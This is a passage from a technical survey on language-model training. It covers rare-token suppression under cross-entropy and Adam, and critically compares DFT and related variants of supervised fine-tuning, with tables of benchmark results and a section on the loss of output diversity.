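"The film was" may occur thousands of times in a training set, but a passage of several hundred words usually occurs once. The empirical distribution after such a passage gives probability 1 to the token that followed and 0 to every other token, so its entropy is zero. The first condition has nothing to constrain, because it applies to pairs of seen tokens and only one token has been seen. In Thrampoulidis's analysis, the problem becomes ordinary classification with one correct label for each input. Every competing token counts as unseen, and the loss pushes its probability towards zero, however reasonable the token may be.

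If training carried this suppression to its limit, a model would memorise its training text and predict a single continuation for every long context. The calibration results show that pre-training stops well short of this, probably mainly because contexts share parameters. Suppose "The film was excellent" and "The movie was superb" each occur once, and the network gives the two contexts the same vector $h$. It must then predict the same distribution after both, and the loss is lowest when "excellent" and "superb" each get a probability of 0.5. The average reward depends on the word frequencies pooled across both contexts, so neither word counts as unseen in either. If the vectors are only similar, the network can in principle separate the contexts, but this requires large weights that take many training steps to build up.

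A single pass over the data is too short for that, because each long context contributes only one step. Fine-tuning often repeats a small data set several times, which gives the one-hot labels more influence and can make models overconfident.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also limits the fall. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) used weight decay that multiplied the final layer's weights by 0.9999 at each step. At that rate, a weight with no other updates would lose 63% of its size over 10,000 steps. The push on an unseen token weakens as its probability falls, so the shrinking eventually balances the push.

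Some developers also restrict the logits directly. Google's Gemma 2 models use soft-capping, which passes each logit through a function that keeps it between −30 and 30 by default. The gap between two tokens' logits then cannot exceed 60, but a gap of 60 already makes one token about $10^{26}$ times as likely as the other. Another common method, z-loss, penalizes the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. Stollenwerk and colleagues show that z-loss does not stop a single logit from falling forever, because a token with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to the denominator.

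### Rare tokens and their output vectors

Some tokens are almost never the target in any context. As in the simple classification model described earlier, a gradient step moves each token's output vector $w_a$, its vector in the final layer, along the context's vector $h$:

$$\Delta w_a = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}(a = x) - \pi(a)\big)\, h.$$

The target's vector moves towards $h$, and every other token's vector moves away from $h$ in proportion to its probability. If a token comes next at only one position in 100,000, its vector moves towards the $h$ at that position and away from the $h$ at each of the other 99,999.

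Counting the pushes is misleading because they differ in size. If the model gives the token its correct probability of one in 100,000 throughout, the downward pushes on its logit add up to about 1, which balances the single upward push. But a model starts training by giving all tokens roughly equal probability, which is far too high for the rare ones. Training pushes these down early, and the rarest may not get an upward push for a long time. Larger vocabularies make this worse because each token occurs less often on average. Li and colleagues calculate that, in a set of a million images with 256 tokens each, the average token occurs 31,250 times if the vocabulary has 8,192 entries but only 1,280 times if it has 200,000.

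Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, reported that most token vectors in trained models end up pointing in similar directions, within a narrow cone, and argued that this limits how much the vectors can express. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) summarises their explanation that rare and unused tokens push all the representations away from the origin in one direction. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, disputed that the vectors form a cone. They found that the vectors drift together in common directions, and attributed this to each training step moving every vector except the target token's in the same direction.

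#### Blocking the downward pushes

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens by switching off parts of their gradient. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia articles and treated a fifth of the vocabulary as rare. When they froze the rare tokens' vectors at their starting values, a score for how evenly all the vectors spread out (1 is perfectly even) rose from 0.29 to 0.74. But the model predicted rare tokens much worse, because training no longer moved their vectors towards the right contexts.

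They then kept the upward pull and blocked only some of the downward pushes. Blocking the pushes from positions with a common target reduced the perplexity of rare tokens almost tenfold, while blocking those from positions where another rare token was the target made little difference. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical target probability of 1 in 100.

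Yu and colleagues used this result to build a training method that weakens the harmful pushes according to how rare each token is. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the perplexity of rare tokens from 439 to 75. The model's own text contained 345 different rare tokens, compared with 91 after ordinary training and 300 in human text. These gains don't necessarily mean that ordinary training had pushed the rare tokens too low. The rare-token perplexity covers only positions where a rare token came next, so it improves whenever a model gives rare tokens more probability everywhere. The extra probability does harm at the other positions, where the perplexity of common tokens rose slightly, from 13.30 to 13.35. Overall perplexity was 15.51 with both methods.

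#### The role of the Adam optimizer

The explanation by Biś and colleagues leaves out the size of the pushes. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out that the gradients on all the output vectors add to zero at every step, as the pushes on the logits do in the four-token example. So under plain gradient descent, the average output vector never moves, no matter how many vectors move away from $h$.

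Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this running average is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. For the same gradient, a token that is a hundred times rarer gets an update about ten times as large. The downward pushes on rare tokens grow relative to the upward pushes on common ones, so the pushes no longer sum to zero and the average vector drifts.

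The proposed remedy, Coupled Adam, uses the same running average for every token's vector. For a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the evenness score rose from 0.10 to 0.83. The length of the average vector fell from 82% of a typical vector's length to 3%, and the test loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97. A model with 760 million parameters trained on only 5 billion tokens had a slightly higher loss with Coupled Adam than with standard Adam, 2.86 against 2.85.

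The drift itself does not suppress any token. If every output vector shifts by the same amount, every logit in a context changes by the same number, which the softmax cancels. The evenness score does change, because it measures directions from the origin. The large jump in that score therefore exaggerates the practical effect, and the lower loss is better evidence of it. These models also used the same vectors as input embeddings, where a common shift does not cancel.

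A large shift can still cause numerical trouble, because computers round large logits more coarsely. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained small models at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss rose above its best value, averaged over the rates. For their largest model, with 221 million parameters, the average rise was 0.41 with no countermeasure and 0.25 with weight decay. It was 0.06 when they subtracted the average output vector after every step, which doesn't change the probabilities.

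Uneven representations also have sources other than rare tokens. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023) found the same crowding of directions in models whose training objectives should avoid the rare-token effect, and in models for data other than text. The paper measured vectors inside the network, though, so its finding does not contradict the account of the output vectors.

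#### Tokens missing from the training text

Developers often build a vocabulary from different text than they use for training, so some tokens may never appear in training. Training only pushes the output vectors of these absent tokens away from $h$, and it pushes them all at the same steps and in the same directions. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find such tokens. They averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for others that pointed the same way. They suggest that the shared direction lets a model give very negative logits to all the tokens that are never correct.

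For OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data, each token's similarity to unused tokens closely tracked how often it occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also prompted many models to repeat the suspicious tokens and counted those whose probability stayed below 1%. These typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built its vocabulary from the model's training data, had 10 such tokens. GPT-J 6B, which took its vocabulary from the older GPT-2, had 200, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which appears in the paper's title.

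Most of the models in the study have separate vectors for reading and predicting each token. If a token never occurs in training, both vectors stay untrained, so a model may fail to repeat the token because it cannot recognise it in the prompt. The repetition test therefore doesn't measure how much of the failure comes from suppression of the output vector.

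## Whether the inverse-probability weight harms fine-tuning

Cross-entropy training needs the weight $1/\pi$ to make a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. This is a sensible aim for pre-training, but in fine-tuning the model has already learned a great deal, the data set is small, and developers usually care more about correct answers than about how often people chose one phrasing over another. *On the Generalization of SFT* argues that the weight does harm at this stage, and proposes DFT, a one-line code change that cancels it. In the paper's experiments, mathematics scores were more than 50% higher with DFT than with ordinary SFT for four of the five models. In later experiments, DFT did worse than SFT on some tasks, and on some it did worse than no fine-tuning at all.

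### The argument against the weight

The implied reward is sparse, because only the demonstration earns it, and its size, $1/\pi$, has no upper limit. According to the paper, these two features together produce very large gradients and unstable training, and the model overfits the few demonstrations it found most surprising. The paper offers this as an explanation for why SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning, in which every correct answer earns the same reward.

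SFT and DFT both have sparse rewards. DFT cancels the inverse-probability weight, which changes the target token's reward from $1/\pi$ to 1 and leaves every other token's reward at zero. Sparsity therefore cannot explain why the two methods give different results, so the argument has to rest on the weight.

### How large an update can get

The weight does grow without limit, but the gradient does not grow with it. With respect to the logits, the gradient of $\log \pi(x)$ is $e_x - \pi$, where $e_x$ is a list with a 1 for the target and a 0 for every other token. Its squared length is

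$$\big(1 - \pi(x)\big)^2 + \sum_{a \neq x} \pi(a)^2 \;\le\; 2\,\big(1 - \pi(x)\big)^2.$$

The inequality holds because the competitors' probabilities add to $1 - \pi(x)$, and the squares of positive numbers never add to more than the square of their sum. The gradient's length therefore stays below $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. In the four-token example, the target's weight is 10 and the length is 1.11. If the target's probability were one in a million, its weight would be a million, but the gradient would be at most 27% longer than in the example.

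*On the Generalization of SFT* writes the cross-entropy gradient as $\frac{1}{\pi(x)} \nabla \pi(x)$ and the DFT gradient as $\nabla \pi(x)$, which makes the first look like an amplified version of the second. But with respect to the logits,

$$\nabla \pi(x) = \pi(x)\,(e_x - \pi),$$

so $\nabla \pi(x)$ already contains a factor that vanishes for unlikely targets. The weight only cancels this factor. The gradient on the network's parameters also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and that can be large, but it does not contain $1/\pi$ either.

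In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as variance that grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero. But that variance comes from sampling tokens, which SFT does not do.

One part of the argument survives. Cross-entropy gives its strongest corrections to the least likely targets, and DFT does not:

| Target's probability | Push on its logit, cross-entropy | Push on its logit, DFT |
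|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DFT pushes hardest when the target has a probability of 0.5, and equally hard at 0.10 and 0.90. Its pushes are smaller overall, but that matters little with the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates so that halving the whole loss barely changes the steps. The more important effect is that DFT changes which tokens most influence the direction of each step.

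Whether this is an improvement depends on why a target was unlikely. Li, He and colleagues distinguish cases where the model is uncertain, and the demonstration may supply something new, from cases where the model confidently prefers a reasonable alternative, and the demonstration may be noise. Cross-entropy corrects the model strongly in both cases, while DFT corrects it weakly. DFT is close to the reverse of focal loss, an older method for training classifiers that gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. *On the Generalization of SFT* defends the reversal by arguing that memorisation has replaced underfitting as the main danger, which is a claim about models and data that cannot be settled algebraically.

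### The end point without the weight

The DFT gradient equals that of $-\pi(x)$, so DFT maximises the target's probability instead of its logarithm. Averaged over every occurrence of a context, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_a p(a)\, \pi(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is again the frequency of token $a$. This is a weighted average of the frequencies, with the model's probabilities as the weights. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest frequency. In the film example, a model that matches the frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores $0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$, while a model that always predicts "excellent" scores 0.70.

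Cross-entropy would leave the matching model where it is. Without the weight, each token's average reward is simply its frequency, and the average under the policy is 0.54, so every token has an advantage that differs from zero:

| Next token | Frequency and model's probability | Average reward | Advantage | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.16 | +0.112 |
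| superb | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.068 |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.44 | −0.044 |

When a context occurs only once, both losses push the probability of its single observed token towards 1, though at different speeds. But if similar contexts share parameters, their continuations compete much as the three words do here, and DFT favours the most common one.

The model's initial probabilities also matter. Suppose the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each. Cross-entropy raises the logit of "excellent" by 0.69 times the step size, while DFT raises it by 0.005 times the step size, about 140 times less. With enough steps DFT would still converge on "excellent", but a fine-tuning run may end long before that. In practice, DFT concentrates probability on tokens that the data support and to which the model already gave high probability, and it is slow to correct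 confident mistakes.

### Results in mathematics

*On the Generalization of SFT* trained five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from the public NuminaMath-CoT collection. It tested them on five sets of competition and university problems and scored each model by its average accuracy over 16 sampled solutions per problem.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
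| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT lowered accuracy on some of the harder benchmarks, while DFT avoided this. On OlympiadBench, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 15.88% to 12.63% with SFT and rose to 27.08% with DFT. DFT stayed ahead at all four learning rates tested, from $10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, so a badly chosen learning rate does not explain the gap. With cleaner demonstrations, the same model reached 29.16% with SFT and 38.19% with DFT, narrowing the gap from about 14 points to 9. This is consistent with part of DFT's advantage coming from ignoring noise, but the run also used fewer examples and three passes through the data.

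Other groups have reproduced the result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report 17.00 with cross-entropy and 32.75 without the weight. Xie and colleagues report 16.72 and 32.94. Li, He and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and got an average of 32.31 for DFT (standard deviation 0.92), against 15.41 for SFT.

Gan and colleagues found a much smaller advantage with the same model and the same number of NuminaMath examples. Over their six benchmarks, SFT averaged 46.8 and DFT 49.7. Two of these benchmarks also appear in the original paper, so the scores can be set side by side:

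| Benchmark and study | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23, *On the Generalization of SFT* | 19.38 | 18.75 | 38.13 |
| AMC23, Gan and colleagues | 30.16 | 31.25 | 36.40 |
| Minerva Math, *On the Generalization of SFT* | 8.51 | 13.04 | 20.94 |
| Minerva Math, Gan and colleagues | 10.51 | 23.99 | 23.75 |

The DFT scores are similar in the two studies, but the SFT scores are far apart. On AMC23, the scores of the untrained model are also far apart, and training can't explain that difference. The studies must have tested the models differently, and the size of DFT's advantage seems to depend heavily on how the models are tested.

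### Better mathematics or a sharper distribution

Sampling is one aspect of testing that could matter this much. *On the Generalization of SFT* sampled at temperature 1.0, drawing each token from the model's own unadjusted probabilities. A worked solution may have hundreds of tokens, and each draw has some chance of producing an unlikely and wrong continuation. A model that concentrates its probability on its most likely tokens produces fewer such errors, even if those tokens haven't changed. DFT sharpens a distribution in this way, as the end-point calculation shows. Sampling at a lower temperature has a similar effect without any training, so comparing DFT with SFT at several temperatures would show how much of the gain comes from sharpening.

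Several results suggest that sharpening is a large part of the explanation. In one experiment in the DFT paper, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated solutions to 100,000 problems, and the researchers kept about 140,000 that reached the correct answer. The model averaged 23.97 after ordinary SFT on these solutions and 35.43 after DFT, compared with 32.00 after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model wrote the solutions itself, so the surprising habits of other writers cannot explain the difference between SFT and DFT. Without the filter for correct answers, the token frequencies would have matched the model's probabilities, so cross-entropy would have had nothing to correct on average. DFT would still have pushed the model towards the likeliest tokens.

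The paper's analysis of token probabilities shows the same pattern. SFT mainly raised the probabilities of training tokens that had been unlikely, while DFT moved more tokens into both the highest and lowest probability ranges. The lowest-probability tokens after DFT were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let", where a writer often has a choice.

Li, Qiu and colleagues tested which tokens cause the harm. They kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss, including its inverse-probability weight, but left out every target with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 32.04, almost as much as without the weight, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.16, slightly above its 36.51 without the weight. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ignoring unlikely targets, and the shape of the loss for the remaining tokens matters much less. In a finer test on the smaller model,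 they traced most of cross-entropy's poor result to the least likely tenth of the targets.

Training on only the most likely tenth of tokens gave the best results. The model already predicts these tokens with near certainty, so it can learn hardly any mathematics from them. This result also fits the sharpening explanation, because training on these tokens can still make the model more confident.

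#### Weighting by entropy

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) is one way to separate the two kinds of unlikely target. It weights each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, which Li, He and colleagues describe as the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens divided by its maximum, $\log 20$. An unlikely target therefore counts for little when the model puts most of its probability on another token, because the entropy is low, but keeps most of its weight when the probability is spread over many tokens.

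EAFT would give a weight of $1.03 / 1.39 = 0.74$ if applied to all four tokens of the running example, compared with 0.10 under DFT. If token A instead had a probability of 0.97 and the other three had 0.01 each, the EAFT weight would drop to 0.12 and the DFT weight to 0.01. Both methods give little weight to a demonstration that contradicts a confident prediction, but only DFT also gives little weight to an unlikely target when the prediction is uncertain.

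If confident conflicts were what hurt SFT in mathematics, EAFT should help about as much as DFT, but it did not help in the comparison by Li, He and colleagues. They tested ordinary SFT through a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed), along with EAFT, DFT and ProFit, which leaves out targets below a probability threshold.

| Mathematics average | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
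|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.47 | 21.93 | 20.00 |
| EAFT | 14.40 | 22.73 | 19.75 |
| ProFit | 26.92 | 34.44 | 32.67 |
| DFT | 32.81 | 37.52 | 34.66 |

Only the methods that drop unlikely targets even when the model is uncertain raise the scores. Sharpening also affects sampled text most at uncertain positions. For all three models, EAFT did slightly better than SFT on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which better match its purpose of reducing forgetting. This single comparison was run by a group with a competing method, but it is evidence against the idea that DFT works mainly by protecting confident knowledge.

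### Tasks on which the model knows less

A method that relies on the model's expectations should fail when those expectations are poor. *On the Generalization of SFT* tested this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The paper recommends ordinary SFT for teaching new facts, because a model gives low probability to facts it has not learned.

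Li, Qiu and colleagues made this dependence the subject of their study, which covers eight models, 27 benchmarks and seven domains. They use a family of losses,

$$f_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1 - \pi^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which approaches cross-entropy as $\alpha$ goes to zero and has the DFT gradient at $\alpha = 1$. The push on the target's logit is $\pi^\alpha (1 - \pi)$. It is strongest at a probability of $\alpha / (1 + \alpha)$, so larger values of $\alpha$ shift the emphasis towards targets that the model already expects. With $\alpha = 10$, the strongest push is at a probability of 0.91.

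A model's average probability for the target tokens before training is a rough measure of what it knows about a task. This average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematical solutions. It was about 0.50 on medical reasoning and only about 0.01 on synthetic puzzles that use figfonts, which are large letters drawn with keyboard characters.

Removing the inverse-probability weight helped in mathematics, made little difference in medicine and badly hurt performance on the puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after cross-entropy training and none after training without the weight. A score for how closely its answers resembled the correct ones rose from 45 to 82 with cross-entropy training but fell to 10 without the weight. The model gave the right tokens so little probability that, without the weight, the few targets it did expect must have supplied nearly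 all of the gradient. The best value of $\alpha$ on these puzzles was 0.1, the smallest tested.

Their other experiments mostly fit the pattern. Cross-entropy did better for instruction tuning in languages with little training text, and the unweighted loss did better for programming. For general instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 models, judges preferred cross-entropy at 3 billion parameters and the unweighted loss at 14 billion.

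Li, Qiu and colleagues also prove that one loss is better for strong models and the other for weak models, but the proof covers only the first instant of training. For weak models, it assumes that the model gives every token the same probability. The unweighted gradient is then the cross-entropy gradient divided by the vocabulary size, so in this case the theorem shows only that smaller steps make slower progress. Adam would largely remove that difference in step size. The failure on the puzzles is better evidence than the theorem, and it probably arose because the targets did not all have the same probability.

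#### Results that do not fit

The table collects results from outside the favourable cases. All figures are percentages, averaged over several benchmarks where the study used more than one.

| Study | Model and task | Before training | With the weight | Without the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B, medicine | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Xie and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.55 | 47.41 | 38.60 |
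| Xie and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B, medicine | 20.92 | 32.99 | 36.47 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (OpenR1) | 15.76 | 40.55 | 32.20 |
| Gan and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 35.97 | 34.36 | 32.40 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, programming | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 |
| Li, He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, programming | 39.70 | 45.72 | 40.04 |

The first two rows use the same model and medical data set. Their scores with the weight are close, but removing it lowered the score by 1.3 points in one study and 8.8 in the other. Differences of a few points between methods in a single training run are therefore not very reliable.

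The OpenR1 row is harder to reconcile with the account of strong and weak models. OpenR1 contains long mathematical solutions written by a reasoning model, and Xie and colleagues trained on about 15,000 of them. Removing the weight raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 19.71 to 39.00 but lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter version. If knowledge of the task determined the effect, the larger model should have benefited more. In medicine, too, removing the weight helped the smaller LLaMA model and hurt the larger one. What a model already knows matters in the extreme cases, but it does not reliably predict the outcome in between.

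The results for programming are also less clear than the first experiments suggested. *On the Generalization of SFT* found that DFT beat SFT on average for three Qwen models, including two that specialise in code. Li, He and colleagues found that DFT trailed SFT for two of their three models, and Zhu and colleagues found that DFT left LLaMA-2-7B slightly worse than before training. LLaMA-2-7B is older and probably has less prior knowledge of code, so at least that last result is to be expected.

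### Anchoring the model

Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why DFT should beat SFT, together with a reason why it might become unstable. The theory starts from the inequality

$$u \ge 1 + \log u,$$

whose two sides are equal only at $u = 1$. If $u$ is the ratio between the model's probability for a response and the probability under the distribution that produced the demonstrations, the inequality turns the log-likelihood into a lower bound on expected reward, up to constants. SFT raises this bound. When the model's probability falls to a tenth of the reference, $u$ is 0.1 but the right-hand side is −1.30, so the bound says little. DFT corresponds to a different reference distribution, which favours demonstrations that the model already finds likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives a strictly tighter bound whenever the model's probabilities for the demonstrations differ.

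The tighter bound applies to a reward that is 1 for reproducing a demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise, whereas the benchmarks accept any route to the correct answer. The proof therefore shows that DFT tracks exact imitation more closely, which is unsurprising for a method that maximises the probability of the demonstration, but it does not show that DFT generalises better.

The practical warning is more useful. Demonstrations that the model finds likely get more weight, which makes them likelier still. In training on medical questions, DFT moved the model far from its starting point. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the DFT loss,

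$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. The penalty becomes large if the trained model gives almost no probability to a token that the original model considered plausible, so it directly opposes sharpening.

The film example shows how strongly. If the original model matches the frequencies, the average push on the logit of token $a$ becomes

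$$\pi(a)\Big(p(a) - \sum_b p(b)\,\pi(b)\Big) + \lambda\,\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(a) - \pi(a)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the pushes balance when "excellent", "superb" and "dull" have probabilities of 0.973, 0.019 and 0.008. The rarer words no longer vanish, but the distribution is still much sharper than the one in the data.

This light anchor made a large difference in the experiments. With 10,000 medical examples, LLaMA-2-7B went from 31.38 to 33.37 with SFT, 29.19 with DFT and 42.03 with anchored DFT. (Elsewhere the paper gives 25.97 for DFT in this setting.) SFT scored only 30.95 with the same kind of penalty, so the gain requires both DFT and the anchor. With 100,000 examples, DFT scored 38.06 without the anchor and 39.98 with it, against 35.71 for SFT. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B trained on 100,000 examples scored 19.15 with SFT, 26.04 with DFT and 30.50 with anchored DFT, but with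 30,000 examples plain DFT was half a point ahead of the anchored version. The anchor's extra model also increases memory use, from 39 to 88 gigabytes for full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B.

### Changing only some of the updates

Gan and colleagues' method, GFT, multiplies the coefficient by $\pi$, as DFT does, but only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold. Tokens that the model already predicts well keep their inverse-probability weight. The best threshold was about 0.7. Accuracy was lower with a small threshold, which corrects few tokens, and with a large one, which weakens too many useful updates.

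GFT also compares several responses to each problem and rewards the better ones, so isolating the effect of the weight requires an ablation, which removes one component at a time. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.66 with ordinary SFT, 63.91 with only the threshold, 65.97 with only the comparison of responses, and 70.50 with both, so the threshold added between 3 and 5 points. Gan and colleagues report that training became volatile without the threshold, and attribute this to exploding gradients. The bound on the logit gradient rules out that explanation for the plain SFT loss, but their full method also trains on the model's own failures, which can cause instability in other ways.

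Xie and colleagues see a different fault in DFT. When the target's probability approaches zero, the gradient vanishes, whether the demonstration was a mistake or precisely the thing the model needed to learn. Their method, Target-SFT, published in June 2026, fills the gap with the second model mentioned earlier. The target distribution is

$$Q = \pi(x)\, e_x + \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\, \tilde\pi,$$

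where $\tilde\pi$ is a blend of the model being trained and the second model, the teacher. For an expected token the method behaves much like SFT. For an unexpected token it mostly follows the blend, so the model still gets a correction, but from the teacher and not from the demonstration.

Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and data set tested. It also did well where DFT had failed, scoring 49.50 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OpenR1 and 47.73 with LLaMA-3.1-8B in medicine, although ordinary SFT reached 47.41 in the latter case without a teacher. Training on a fixed mixture of the demonstrations and the teacher's predictions scored lower in every setting, so the advantage does not come from the teacher alone. But learning with a good teacher is an easier problem than the one DFT addresses, which is learning from demonstrations alone.

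### Reversing an update after training

DFT, ProFit and EAFT all multiply the cross-entropy gradient of a demonstrated token by a weight that is zero or positive. In their September 2026 paper on token reweighting, Li, He and colleagues point out that such a weight can shrink or enlarge the update but never reverse it. If an earlier step taught the model something harmful, a small weight on later steps will not remove it. They acknowledge that this holds only for a token's direct effect on its own logits. Because tokens share parameters, training on one token can undo what the model learned from another.

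Their own method, SCALE, leaves SFT unchanged and corrects the result afterwards. It stores everything that fine-tuning changed as a separate low-rank adapter and freezes both the adapter and the original model. It then learns a multiplier $\lambda$ that scales the adapter's contribution at each token and in each part of the network. A multiplier of 1 keeps the change, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. On mathematical text, about 40% of the multipliers in the two Qwen2.5-Math models were negative and another 40% were above 1.

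SCALE averaged 37.84, 43.60 and 36.57 in mathematics for the three models in the EAFT comparison, 2 to 6 points above DFT. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multipliers and reported the one that scored best on the test problems. With the range fixed, three seeds for the smallest model averaged 37.83, so the result is stable across seeds, but the fixed range was the one that had already scored best. In programming, reversal did not always help. In one test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, blocking negative multipliers raised the score from 49.80 to 52.64.

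The way SCALE learns its multipliers is better evidence about the weight than the scores are. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, regardless of whether they are correct. This raised the smallest model's average by more than 20 points over the 15.47 of ordinary SFT. When Li, He and colleagues instead trained the same multipliers with cross-entropy on the demonstrations, the average rose by less than one point, to 16.17.

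Lowering entropy helps only if the model already favours the correct answer. In a choice between two answers, reducing entropy pushes the probability of the correct one towards 1 if it starts at 0.6, but towards 0 if it starts at 0.4. Li, He and colleagues derive this condition for their method, and it would also explain why DFT helped Qwen models with mathematics but failed completely on the figfont puzzles.

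## Loss of diversity and overconfidence after supervised training

Concentrating a model's probability on its most likely tokens can raise its score on single samples, but it can also make other valid answers rare. Most fine-tuning sets contain one response per prompt, and the loss lowers the probability of every other response, including valid ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the example of training on "I like coffee", which lowers the probability of "tea" as well as of words that make no sense.

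Li, Chen and colleagues consider the problem milder in pre-training, where training on other sentences with "tea" in the same place raises its probability again. A small fine-tuning set may contain no such sentence, and each further pass over the data trains the model further towards "coffee".

### Other responses during fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned on the preferred responses from their 5,000 preference pairs. To track the alternatives directly, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, repeating the measurement every 25 updates.

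| Response to a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The demonstration | rises throughout |
| Paraphrases of the demonstration by ChatGPT | rises slightly, then falls |
| A less preferred answer to the same prompt | rises slightly, then falls |
| An unrelated English sentence | rises slightly, then falls |
| The demonstration's words in random order | falls throughout |
| The demonstration for a different training prompt | rises throughout, but more slowly |

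The early rise comes from shared parameters, since a training step that makes one piece of fluent English more likely also makes similar text more likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute the later fall to the shrinking gradient. They argue that as the model learns the demonstration, this indirect lift weakens and the downward push outweighs it. This explanation seems incomplete, because the lift and the push come from the same gradient and shrink together. Part of the reason may be that training can raise the probability of the tokens a paraphrase shares with the demonstration only as far as 1, while the log-probability of the paraphrase's word can fall without limit where the two differ.

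The last row may help explain some hallucinations. If fine-tuning makes the answer to one question more likely as a reply to another, the model may answer the second question with phrases or facts from the answer to the first.

These curves do not measure how varied the model's output is, which requires sampling responses and comparing them. In one comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the demonstrations from about −130 to −90. Even a response at −90 has a probability of roughly $10^{-39}$, so the model would practically never produce any of these exact texts, before or after training.

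### Token entropy, variety and success within k attempts

Papers on diversity report three quantities that can change independently: token entropy, the variety of whole responses to the same prompt, and pass@k (success within $k$ attempts, often called coverage). Self-BLEU, a common measure of variety, scores the overlap in words and phrases between responses from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more variety.

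Suppose a model chooses between two proof methods with its first token, at even odds, and then writes 99 more tokens with certainty. Its average token entropy is 0.007 nats, yet two sampled proofs use different methods half the time. A model that always uses the same method but picks between two synonyms with even odds at every token has an average entropy of 0.69 nats, a hundred times higher. Neither entropy depends on whether the proofs are correct.

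Entropy can also fall without the model losing any correct answers. For example, a model might give equal probability to two correct answers and eight wrong ones. If training removes the wrong ones and leaves the two correct ones equally likely, entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, and the chance of a correct first attempt rises from 20% to 100%.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) measured the variety of responses before and after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with demonstrations. A language model graded the quality of the responses from 0 to 5.

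| Model and task | Overlap before | Overlap after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B, small prompts | 12.7 | 44.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B, small prompts | 13.9 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
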